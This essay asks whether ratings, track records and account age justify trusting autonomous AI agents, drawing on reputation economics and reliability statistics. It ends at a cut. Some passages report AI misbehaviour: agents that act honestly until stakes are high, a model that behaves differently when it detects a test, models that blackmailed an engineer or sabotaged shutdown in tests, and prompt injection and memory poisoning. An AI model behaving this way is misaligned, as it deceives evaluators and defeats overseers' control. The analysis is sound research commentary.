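# Track records and account history as grounds for trusting autonomous AI agents

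## What a reputation does, and why it is being extended to AI agents

Online markets let strangers do business by keeping a record of each account's completed sales, ratings and opening date. Some of these accounts now belong to AI agents, and the people and firms that deal with them have to decide how much weight to give an agent's record.

Suppose a small firm needs 4,000 invoices checked against its bank statements. An agent that nobody at the firm has used offers to do the work for $200, but it would need access to the firm's books. Almost all the firm can see about the agent is that its account has two years of history and 300 good ratings.

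An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through an account, wallet or interface. Its operator is whoever runs and configures it. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that can be held accountable for it. The operator and principal may be the same company or two companies that have never dealt with each other directly. The firm with the invoices sees only an identifier, which is the name, key, wallet or account that a record is attached to.

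The account page also mixes several kinds of evidence. A track record is the stored history of what was done under the identifier, such as 340 jobs with their delivery dates and two disputes that ended in refunds. A reputation score, such as 4.9 stars from 300 raters, summarises what other parties thought of that history. Account age is the time since somebody created the identifier. An account that opened in December 2024 is two years old in December 2026 even if it sat idle for the first twenty months.

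### Informing and punishing

A reputation system tells buyers things about a seller that they could not find out for themselves, and it deters cheating, because a seller who cheats one customer loses others who hear of it. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes both functions and adds that without such information bad sellers tend to drive out good ones, since buyers who cannot tell them apart will not pay for quality. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) points out that a driver's rating on Uber serves both functions. A low rating warns passengers off, and the platform removes drivers whose rating falls below a certain threshold.

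How widely must word travel for the punishment to bite? Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, give a simple condition, which they had first derived in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998). In their model people meet at random, never twice, and one of each pair can help the other at a cost *c* to the helper and a benefit *b* to the recipient. Nobody can repay a favour directly. Help comes back, if at all, from third parties who know that the helper has a good name, and this is what "indirect reciprocity" means. Cooperation can last only if the probability *q* of knowing another person's reputation exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit:

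*q* > *c*/*b*

Refusing to help saves the cost of helping, *c*. If the next potential helper has heard about the refusal, which happens with probability *q*, the refuser loses the benefit of being helped, *b*. The expected loss is therefore *qb*, and refusing is the better choice whenever *c* is larger than *qb*. If careful work costs $20 more than careless work and is worth $100 to the customer, care is worthwhile only when partners know each other's reputation in more than one encounter in five. If care costs $80 more, they must know it in more than four out of five.

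Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation. In simulations, people who help everyone can multiply among those who help selectively, until there are enough of them for cheats to exploit and take over. Cooperation also depends on how people judge others. Nowak and Sigmund report an analysis of 4,096 strategies, each combining a way of acting with a way of assessing others. Eight were both cooperative and stable. Unlike an average of star ratings, all eight distinguish a justified refusal to help (the other party was a known cheat) from an unjustified one.

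Laboratory experiments support the general idea. Many players became more than twice as likely to give money away once they knew others would learn of it. Some gave even when nobody would find out, so among people reputation adds to a generosity that does not depend on it.

### What a good name is worth among people

Observational studies of eBay had trouble isolating the effect of reputation, because sellers with long records also tend to write better listings and answer emails faster. Resnick and colleagues avoided this problem by working with an established dealer in vintage postcards, their co-author John Swanson, who had a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. Swanson made up 200 pairs of closely matched lots. One lot from each pair, chosen at random, went on sale under his established name, and the other under one of seven new names that he also ran. The two lots in each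 pair appeared in different weeks, with the same starting price and service.

Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from just below zero to about 18%, though the researchers' planned one-sided test was significant. The established name also sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new names, but that difference could be due to chance.

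In a second, smaller experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new names, left one or two complaints on each, and compared 35 more pairs. The complaints made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay. Buyers seem to have missed a useful warning. In eBay data from a single day in 1999, sellers with a short, spotless record drew a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of sales, compared with 2.5% for sellers with one earlier blemish, though the second figure rests on only seven bad outcomes. At the time, eBay displayed only the net score beside a listing, and buyers had to click through to find the complaint.

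The same person packed every parcel in the experiment, so the premium measures how much buyers responded to a record, not whether the record gave them accurate information. Swanson sold under eight names for weeks, and no bidder wrote in to say they had noticed it was the same seller. The complaints came from accounts the researchers had invented.

Bad ratings seem to hurt sellers who have more to lose. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8% after the first negative rating. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and did much less damage. Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave the market, and just before leaving they received more complaints than their lifetime average. Because this evidence is observational, some of the fall in sales may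 come from sellers whose service was already getting worse. The rise in complaints before exit is a problem for anyone who relies on a long good record, since it is consistent with sellers who stop taking care once their reputation no longer matters to them.

The best-documented weakness of ratings is that they inflate. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online labour market. The share of contracts that earned a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85%, and the average score rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Better work explains some of this, but they attribute more than half of the rise over six years to softer standards. Employers who called a job "terrible" in their written comments gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. When the platform also asked for private ratings, 28.4% of the employers who said privately that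 they would definitely not rehire a worker had given that worker four stars or more in public.

Filippas and colleagues argue that raters dislike doing harm. As high scores become normal, a middling score hurts the worker more, so fewer raters will give one, and it becomes more damaging still. They were able to test this when, after ten months, the platform began publishing private ratings as batched averages, which made it hard for workers to tell who had given which rating. Fear of retaliation should therefore have played little part, yet the private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. Ratings seem hard to keep honest when they matter to the person rated. It is unclear whether customers would spare an AI agent in the same way. The model predicts less inflation where the rated party can do little to make a bad rating unpleasant for the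 rater, as with products on Amazon, and an AI agent might or might not be able to do so.

In a market like this one, a score of 4.9 is barely above average, but ratings are still useful. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) calibrates a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and finds that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. By that estimate, 300 ratings would be ample if they were all for one seller of one type.

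### Agents as buyers, sellers and raters

Agents have moved quickly into ordinary commerce. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026), the payments commentator David Birch relays Meta's report that shopping is the most common use of its Muse agent, with purchases averaging over $200, and that 10 million people in the United States downloaded the app in 40 days. *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, describes procurement agents that query suppliers, compare prices and issue purchase orders, and warns that methods for verifying an agent's identity and permissions have not kept up. Hu and colleagues add travel booking, contract negotiation and financial portfolio management. Other agents post on social sites and contribute code.

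Agents can already pay in stablecoins, which are crypto tokens pegged to an ordinary currency, but Amazon and JPMorgan block the agents, according to Daodu's *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (2026). It is also not settled whether an agent needs financial standing of its own. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) calls it a mistake to assume that agents that spend for companies will need their own money. If an agent only draws on its principal's funds, a supplier can check the principal's credit and history instead. Cases like the invoice job are harder because there is only the agent's account to judge by.

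Several groups have proposed giving agents reputations like those eBay gives sellers, including the backers of ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard with public registries for agent identity and feedback. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system called Cairn, in which agents check the score of a tool, data source or other agent before using it and submit a rating afterwards. A rating loses half its weight every three days and keeps less than 1% after three weeks, so two years of history would add almost nothing to the last few weeks. In simulations, the scores of unreliable agents came very close to their true success rates as long as most raters were honest. When there were nearly as many dishonest raters as honest ones, the rate of false accusations rose to almost 100%.

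### The argument from record to trust

The inference that the firm would be making can be set out in full. A good record justifies trusting an agent with the next task if:

1. past conduct predicts future conduct;
2. the agent that acts next is the same agent that earned the record;
3. the present holder of the record did not buy it;
4. the record reflects real dealings with independent parties;
5. its holder has more to lose than to gain by cheating;
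6. those who rely on the record can read it.

Each can fail for the account that offers to check invoices. The 300 good ratings may come from small jobs that gave no access to anybody's books, which makes them weak evidence of how the agent behaves when there is something to steal. The operator may have kept the account name but replaced the agent's configuration last week (the model, instructions, tools and memory that determine how it behaves). Somebody may have bought the account. The 300 raters may all be the operator's other accounts, which would be no harder to arrange than the eight names Swanson ran at once.

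The fifth premise depends partly on arithmetic. If the eBay premium carried over, a good reputation would be worth about $16 on a $200 job. The operator would have to weigh those premiums over time, plus any work lost, against whatever an agent could take from the firm at once. On the sixth premise, the eBay buyers who ignored a complaint one click away show that publishing a record does not ensure that anyone reads it properly.

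A reputation can give customers reason to trust an account in two ways. It provides information, because past conduct helps predict future conduct, and it serves as a means of punishment, because an owner who cheats could lose more through a damaged reputation than they gain. A customer might therefore have reason to trust an account even if its agent changed yesterday, provided its owner would lose a great deal by cheating.

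Hu and colleagues list eight preconditions for a working reputation system: persistent identity, behavioural continuity, repeated interaction, memory, observability, sensitivity to sanctions, costly identity and social learning. Several closely match the premises above, but Hu and colleagues also require the rated entity itself to experience a damaged reputation as a loss. Partly for this reason, they conclude that language model agents cannot ground a reputation at all. The fifth premise requires only that the holder of the record have something to lose, and the holder may be a company or a person.

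## How much a clean record proves

The first premise, that past conduct predicts future conduct, is partly a statistical question. If an agent has done 300 jobs without a complaint, how likely is it to do the next one properly?

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave an answer that many later systems have borrowed. For an account with *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, the expected probability that the next outcome will be good is

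(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The formula treats every account as though it had started with one good job and one bad one, so a new account scores 1/2. Three clean jobs raise the score to 4/5, or 80%, and 300 clean jobs raise it to 301/302, or 99.7%. An account with seven good jobs and one bad one also scores 80%, so the score alone does not show how much evidence it is based on.

Because an agent's behaviour may change, Jøsang and Ismail also give old ratings less weight. Chard and colleagues' system, Cairn, uses a version of the formula in which a rating loses half its weight every three days. This makes a change easier to spot, but if the invoice agent's 300 good ratings had arrived evenly over two years, together they would count for less than two new ones, and the formula would give about 74%.

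A customer with a lot to lose may care more about the worst plausible failure rate than about the average. An agent that fails with probability *p* gets through *n* independent jobs cleanly with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains how drug researchers use the rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial. After 300 clean jobs, the bound on an agent's failure rate is still about 1%. The approximation breaks down for very small samples, but the exact bound after three clean jobs is 63%, so an agent that fails at most of its jobs could have got that far by luck.

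### A job worth a thousand times more

Suppose the agent's usual job puts $200 at risk and the firm is considering one that puts $200,000 at risk. At a failure rate of 1%, the expected loss is $2 on the usual job and $2,000 on the new one. For the new job's expected loss to be only $2, the failure rate would have to be one in 100,000. Showing that would take about 300,000 clean jobs, or 2,000 years of work at 150 jobs a year.

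Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions, so that many trivial sales do not dominate the score. This helps only if the account has handled some large jobs.

Engineers met the same problem in aircraft software, where a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior opinion, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so it has only an even chance of lasting as long again. Showing a median time to failure of a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours without a failure, or more than 100,000 years.

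The Beta formula supports the same conclusion. An agent with 300 clean jobs has a 99.7% chance of doing the next one properly, but only about a 50% chance of doing the next 300 without a failure. A firm that plans to hand over its books every month needs the second figure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise defines a model's reliability as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks with no failures.

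Other evidence can add to a record, such as knowledge of how a system was designed or how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could close so large a gap. In one of their examples, an assessor who can test for only a thousand hours must practically start out believing that the system will last a million. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they thought their basic message still held, though they denied having set one numerical limit for all systems. Cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, so more of the doubt was now about whether test runs were judged correctly. For an agent in a marketplace, the judge is usually a customer leaving a rating.

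### Where the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that the failure rate is constant, that one job's outcome does not affect or share a cause with another's, and that the next job is like the past ones.

An operator who changes an agent's model or instructions can suddenly change its failure rate. Even when the agent stays the same, the rate varies from task to task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that a low-cost model tested on simulated airline customer service succeeded on 29.6% of single attempts and succeeded five times out of five on 8.0% of tasks. If the chance of success had been the same for every task and the attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded all five times on only about 0.2% of tasks. The agent apparently did some tasks dependably and others hardly ever, so its average success rate is a poor guide to its reliability on any particular task.

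Small differences between tasks can matter too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Most handled tool errors well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The invoice job differs from the earlier ones by much more than wording, because it gives the agent access to the firm's books. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, use the term "transport assumption" for inferring success rates in deployment from success rates in a test, and point out that the test does not check this assumption. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which predicts how risks grow as people use a model more, also has to assume that future queries resemble those in the evaluation.

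Jobs aren't independent when they share a cause of failure. Suppose the 300 jobs came in ten batches of 30, each from one client with its own invoice format, and the format decided whether the agent got the whole batch right. The record would then amount to ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 26%.

A clean record also proves less if an agent can keep its progress after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that fails all ten of its test attempts at each of the four steps of a dangerous task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% for up to 169 further attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the same conclusion for only ten attempts.

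Ratings also miss failures that customers don't notice. In the airline tests, the agent broke the airline's policy in some runs without triggering an error message. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in their customer service tests, and customers could easily miss some of these. If the invoice agent overlooks a duplicate payment, the client may leave five stars and learn of the error only at the year-end audit, or never. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If customers notice and report only one failure in ten, then 300 clean ratings put an upper limit of 1% on the rate of reported failures but 10% on the true failure rate.

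Reported failures can also be hard to find. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn by describing a task, the right tool or data source appeared in the top five results 65% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time when most reports about it were negative.

### An agent that waits for a large job

A longer record does not help against an agent that behaves well until the stakes are high. Suppose that, before looking at the record, the firm thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is honest and never fails, a 15% chance that it is careless and fails on 5% of jobs, and a 5% chance that it is "waiting", meaning that it does perfect work on small jobs and steals on any job above $10,000. Bayes's rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance that such an agent would produce the record, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

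| Type of agent | Before seeing the record | Chance of 300 clean small jobs | After seeing the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 100% | 94.1% |
| Careless | 15% | 0.00002% | almost 0% |
| Waiting | 5% | 100% | 5.9% |

The record all but rules out carelessness. It doesn't distinguish the honest agent from the waiting one, because both would certainly produce it. The odds are 16 to 1 in favor of the honest agent before and after the record is considered, and would be the same after 300,000 small jobs. On the $200,000 job, a 5.9% chance of theft means an expected loss of about $11,800. The Beta formula would put the loss at about $660, because it treats the large job as one more draw from the same pool.

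A spotless record can even count against an agent. If honest agents make a mistake on one job in 200, only 22% of them will complete 300 jobs without one. An agent that is waiting for a chance to misbehave, and takes more care to protect its score, is more likely to have a clean record that long. In this example, the probability that an agent is of this kind could rise from 5% to as much as 19% after 300 clean jobs.

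People have used good ratings to attempt fraud on eBay. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting there for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

Evidence can shift the odds only if it comes from situations where the two kinds of agent would act differently. Earlier large jobs would count, and so would a test with large sums that the agent could not tell from a real job. The starting odds depend partly on how much the agent's operator could gain by cheating. In simulations by Chard and colleagues, Cairn caught 95% of the agents that answered correctly for a while and then began to give wrong answers, and it caught the rest in longer runs. But it could catch them only after they had started to fail, which is too late for a customer whose single large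 job is the first failure.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

An agent with no plan to deceive can leave the same record as the waiting agent. It might do small jobs well but lose track of entries in a long ledger. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows more generally that a test cannot distinguish between two hypotheses about an agent if both predict the same observations under that test. To demonstrate this, Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model that complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that such models can exist, but not how common they are.

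There is also evidence from models in public use. In tests published in 2025, models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude's behaviour largely to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. That training had been enough for a chat assistant, but the good behaviour did not reliably carry over when the model acted through tools. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and operators often give their agents other names.

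Kutasov and colleagues then tried to fix the problem. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations similar to those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with a small fraction of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Good behaviour can therefore carry over to different settings, but whether it does depends on how the model learned it.

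Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in it. Claude Opus 4.5, without that training, had a blackmail rate of zero on the same kind of test. In situations far from the training examples, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Someone who saw only the blackmail results could not have predicted this difference. A clean record across many kinds of work is therefore better evidence about an unfamiliar job than an equally clean record from one kind.

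### Pooling the records of copies

Evidence about agents is much easier to gather than evidence about people because an operator can run many copies of the same configuration. If 1,000 copies each complete 300 jobs cleanly, together they have the 300,000 clean jobs that a single agent would need 2,000 years to collect. Testers can also give a copy mock jobs with large sums at stake, or give it the same job repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents often failed a task they had completed on another run, which a customer who buys one run would not discover.

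Littlewood and Strigini accepted that the combined history of many copies of a system could demonstrate very high reliability. Their example was the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Pooling works only if the copies share a configuration, which customers can rarely check, and if their failures are not too closely linked. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement can then look like reliability. Suppose 1,000 copies each do one job a day, with a 1% chance of failure per job. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail every day and the problem is soon obvious. If the copies always fail together, all 1,000 fail on about one day in a hundred,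 and the first 60 days will more likely than not pass without a failure. The pooled record would then show 60,000 clean jobs, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.005%, when the true rate is 200 times that.

Using a second agent built on another company's model to check the first helps less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors were strongly correlated, at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of programs written by twelve models. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

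Shared training data may explain part of this. Another cause, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. When one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which this also happened with human programmers. Twenty-seven of them wrote the same program without communicating, and their programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. If the invoice agent and a second agent that checks its work each miss 1% of errors, the firm cannot assume that only one error in 10,000 will get past both.

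## Whether the agent that earned the record is the agent that acts next

Pooled records are useful only if the copies share a configuration, and a single account's record is useful only if its configuration stays the same over time. Ratings attach to the account's identifier, but performance depends on the configuration, and the operator can replace any part of it without telling customers. *SoK* (2026), a review of economic infrastructure for agents, finds this gap in TRAVOS, an older method of estimating reliability from past dealings. TRAVOS assumes steady behaviour and does not tie its estimates to the configuration now in service. To close the gap, the claimed performance, the complete configuration and the claim's period of validity would all have to match the service the customer gets.

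Hu and colleagues compare an agent to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are all eventually replaced, and argue that nothing settles whether an agent is still the same one after its parts have changed. They may be right, but a customer often only needs to know whether the change has affected the agent's chance of doing the job properly, and whether the same person or company still stands to lose if the agent does the job badly.

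### What can change behind a name

An agent can change even if its operator does nothing, because providers often update the models behind a service without notice. Most agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Hu and colleagues cite, rely on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). One provider's update can therefore change the behavior of many accounts while leaving their ratings in place. If the invoice agent's model is updated, its 300 good ratings are evidence about the old model, although the new one may well be better.

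The effect of rewriting an agent's instructions is harder to judge. Hu and colleagues cite research in which assigning a persona to a language model made its output up to six times as toxic, with no change to the model itself. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports a milder effect among characters that had the same build and differed only in their persona descriptions. Their tone, humour and framing varied sharply. Their factual answers stayed correct but differed in completeness, because the persona affected which facts the agent included. Such omissions would still matter to the firm, since an agent can be right about every invoice it mentions and leave out the duplicate payment.

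Wiping an agent's memory doesn't change the model, but it removes what the agent had stored, such as notes on a regular client's invoice format. A record earned mostly with regular clients would then overstate how well the agent now performs, though a new client might see no difference. Adding false memories can do more harm than deleting real ones. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with 98.2% success, using only ordinary queries.

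One name can also cover a whole team of agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household that asks an agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent launches seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and works with a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody can work out which agent chose to do this, and the small agents no longer exist. Ratings for such a service describe the output of the whole team. They stay useful as long as the operator keeps assembling the team in the same way, even if individual agents change.

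An agent's track record can help predict how an exact copy will behave, but penalties for one don't carry over to the other. If the operator runs an exact copy of the invoice agent under a new name, the copy should do the work just as well even though it has no ratings. A bad rating for either agent won't hurt the other. It is uncertain whether a model would treat its copy's loss as its own. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt stated that the machine held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend concern for themselves to their copies, but the prompt's more alarming wording might also explain the increase.

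An agent can be hijacked while its name, owner and configuration all stay the same. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Three hundred clean jobs are evidence that an agent resists such instructions only if some of those jobs contained them. A good reputation can also make the damage worse, because other agents may act on what a trusted agent passes to them.

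### The case against giving agents reputations

Hu and colleagues conclude from problems like these that reputation cannot work for language model agents at all. Their argument has five steps:

1. Reputation works as a loop. Others observe someone's conduct, judge it, and reward or punish it. The resulting reputation affects who gives that party more work, which produces more conduct to judge.
2. The loop needs eight preconditions.
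3. People meet them because each person has one body, which lasts, suffers and cannot be duplicated cheaply.
4. Language model agents have four features that defeat the preconditions.
5. The loop therefore fails in four ways, and a score cannot make an agent trustworthy.

The four features are no fixed boundary, a changeable persona, detachable memory and easy copying. An agent has no fixed boundary because someone can separately replace its model weights (the numbers that training produces), control code, instructions, tool permissions, stored memory or the text of the current task. A few lines of text can give it a new persona, and ordinary use can gradually weaken the old one. In research that Hu and colleagues cite, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster.

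An agent's weights do not change while it works, so anything it appears to learn sits in text or files that an operator can delete. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", in which the agent's context states that it has served a punishment. The agent may produce words of remorse, but the lesson disappears when the context resets. An operator can also replace a punished agent with an identical copy in seconds.

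| Precondition | What it requires | Features of agents that defeat it, according to Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party lasts, so old ratings still apply to it | No fixed boundary; easy copying |
| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Changeable persona; no fixed boundary |
| Repeated interaction | The same parties meet again | Changeable persona; no fixed boundary |
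| Memory | The rated party and the community both keep a record | Detachable memory; easy copying |
| Observability | Others can see conduct or hear about it reliably | Changeable persona; no fixed boundary |
| Sensitivity to sanctions | A damaged name hurts the party that bears it | Detachable memory; easy copying |
| Costly identity | Starting again under a new name is expensive | Easy copying; no fixed boundary |
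| Social learning | Others learn from seeing someone punished | Detachable memory; easy copying |

The failures concern identifiability, predictability, credibility and rehabilitability. Identifiability fails because a name or wallet identifies an account but not the agent using it. An operator can put a worse agent behind a good name, and an imitator can copy a trusted agent's behaviour closely enough to benefit from its credibility. Predictability fails because agents' behaviour changes over time, providers update them without notice, and some models behave differently when they appear to be under test.

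Credibility fails because the score no longer reflects the conduct it is meant to summarise. Agents can also build a long record of trivial jobs in hours, then exploit it on one valuable job. Rehabilitability, the capacity to reform, fails because punishment has no lasting effect on the agent. Hu and colleagues find that none of four standard justifications for punishment (deterrence, retribution, incapacitation and rehabilitation) applies to something that carries no fear from one session to the next, may be unable to suffer, and can reappear immediately after deletion.

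Rating an agent has been compared to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which someone has two or more distinct personality states. Courts have never agreed on how to assign responsibility in such cases, but their difficulty is mainly about blame. A lender, or a firm hiring an invoice agent, can settle for a reasonable forecast and someone to cover the loss if the forecast is wrong.

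### What the identity measurements show

For evidence that agents cannot keep a stable identity, Hu and colleagues rely most heavily on a set of tests from 2025. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a series of written roles and scored it on five measures. Continuity is whether the agent recalls earlier information within a session, and consistency is whether it answers reworded questions alike. Persistence is whether its account of itself and its goals survives a restart. Recovery is how far it returns to its original state after a misleading instruction and a correction. The fifth measure, identifiability, comes from starting the agent *N* times and asking it for its name and role:

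identifiability = (number of runs whose answer lies within a distance δ of the expected description) / *N*

Where several descriptions would be acceptable, the measure uses whichever gives the highest score.

Identifiability was 0 in all five experiments. Consistency was perfect in four of them, continuity and persistence in three each, and recovery in one. Perrier and Bennett report in their discussion, however, that strong corrective prompts did restore the agent. They also caution that the zeros do not mean "a total lack of identity", because under a strict threshold a near miss scores the same as a completely wrong answer.

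The planning tests matter more to a customer. The agent had to choose tools for each stage of a plan while another model inserted irrelevant text. Agents that failed to state their name and role sometimes planned well if they had suitable tools. In the persistence experiment, agents scored perfectly on persistence with or without retrieved memories, but those with memories made worse plans. How an agent describes itself therefore seems a poor guide to how well it works.

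Newer agents also do better at stating who they are. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tested whether deployed agents kept to a written specification of their identity. The agents gave the identifier of their "direct parent" in 48 of 48 answers when asked for single facts, but in only 1 of 48 open-ended self-portraits. In a follow-up, naming the required fields raised complete answers from 0 of 8 to 7 of 8. So the agents had the information, and the prompt largely determined whether they gave it. Scores also depended on the judge, with Claude scoring one set of answers an average of 12.5 percentage points lower than another judge, Astra, did.

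Hu and colleagues also draw on experiments by Douglas and colleagues (2026), which varied whether a model took itself to be one running instance, the underlying weights, a persona, or the whole system of model and tools. They report that changing a model's self-conception altered its behaviour as much as changing its goals did, and that interviewers' expectations influenced how models described themselves. These findings are a good reason to count instructions as part of an agent's configuration, but they do not show that an agent behaves unpredictably when its instructions stay fixed. Douglas and colleagues favour helping AI systems develop coherent and cooperative self-models.

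Perrier and Bennett's earlier *Position* (2025) holds that the causes of unstable identity are intrinsic to language models. It also calls for tests of how well different combinations of memory, tools and prompts preserve an agent's identity. Such tests would be useful only if some combinations preserve identity better than others.

### Which objections succeed

A record can predict conduct even if the thing it describes cannot suffer. A telephone switch loses nothing when people think badly of it, yet its years of service are evidence of how reliable it will be. Hu and colleagues come close to accepting this. They think it is impossible to trust an agent's commitments, but they say that updates, drift and detachable memory only degrade reliance on statistical regularities. Customers can measure that degradation and sometimes reduce it. Frozen weights even help with prediction because they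 make an agent's behavior on its next job more like its behavior on the last, although they also prevent it from learning lasting lessons from punishment.

An agent with a clean record may still be waiting for a large job to cheat on, so punishment is still necessary. If penalties have no effect on the agent, they have to fall on its operator or principal.

One objection Hu and colleagues consider is that companies have reputations despite having no bodies. They answer that a company's reputation depends on people, since shareholders lose money, executives may face prosecution and employees may lose their jobs. This is true, but it weakens their conclusion, because a company-run agent's reputation can depend on the same people.

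Another objection is that customers can hold the operator accountable instead. Hu and colleagues agree that this works when a known operator runs the agent. But when agents delegate to other agents, the person at the top may take the blame for events they barely understood or controlled. Some agents have no principal at all, such as those that keep running after their owners abandon them or that pay their own costs from crypto wallets. Hu and colleagues expect both situations to become more common. Their answer is convincing for agents with no principal but weaker for long chains of delegation, because an operator who cannot control every sub-agent can still choose which ones to use, and the threat of a penalty gives them a reason to choose carefully. Customers can also refuse to deal with an agent unless it has credentials that name a principal.

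One argument for trusting marketplace reviews of products more than reviews of agents is that manufacturers are liable for defects and the products stay the same. This is partly right. Reviews of a kettle describe the same kettle the next buyer will get, while an agent's reviews describe the configurations that earned them, which may have changed since. But whether anyone is liable for an agent depends on who runs it, not on how it works.

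Hu and colleagues argue that even if models are becoming safer and more stable, good behaviour belongs to a particular configuration, which an operator can still swap for another. This is a reason to keep records for each configuration rather than trust a name alone. They also present a theoretical result that any behaviour to which the base model gives a non-zero probability can be triggered by some prompt. The result does not indicate how often such a prompt would appear in ordinary inputs, such as a batch of invoices.

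Hu and colleagues' best reply is that an agent capable of continual learning might learn from penalties, but it would also keep changing with each job, making its old ratings less informative. Yet people also learn, and their records still count because most people change slowly. Hu and colleagues' own account of reputation requires only that behaviour be steady or drift within bounds.

Their argument works against attaching a record to a bare name, but a record could attach to an operator or a fixed configuration instead. A known operator meets most of the eight preconditions. It lasts, deals with customers repeatedly, keeps files, loses income when its reputation suffers, and can learn from what happens to competitors. It is weak on behavioural continuity because it can change the agent at any time. A fixed configuration is as continuous as an agent can be, but it is not harmed by a bad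 reputation. A customer with a lot at stake would want both kinds of record.

### Binding a record to a configuration

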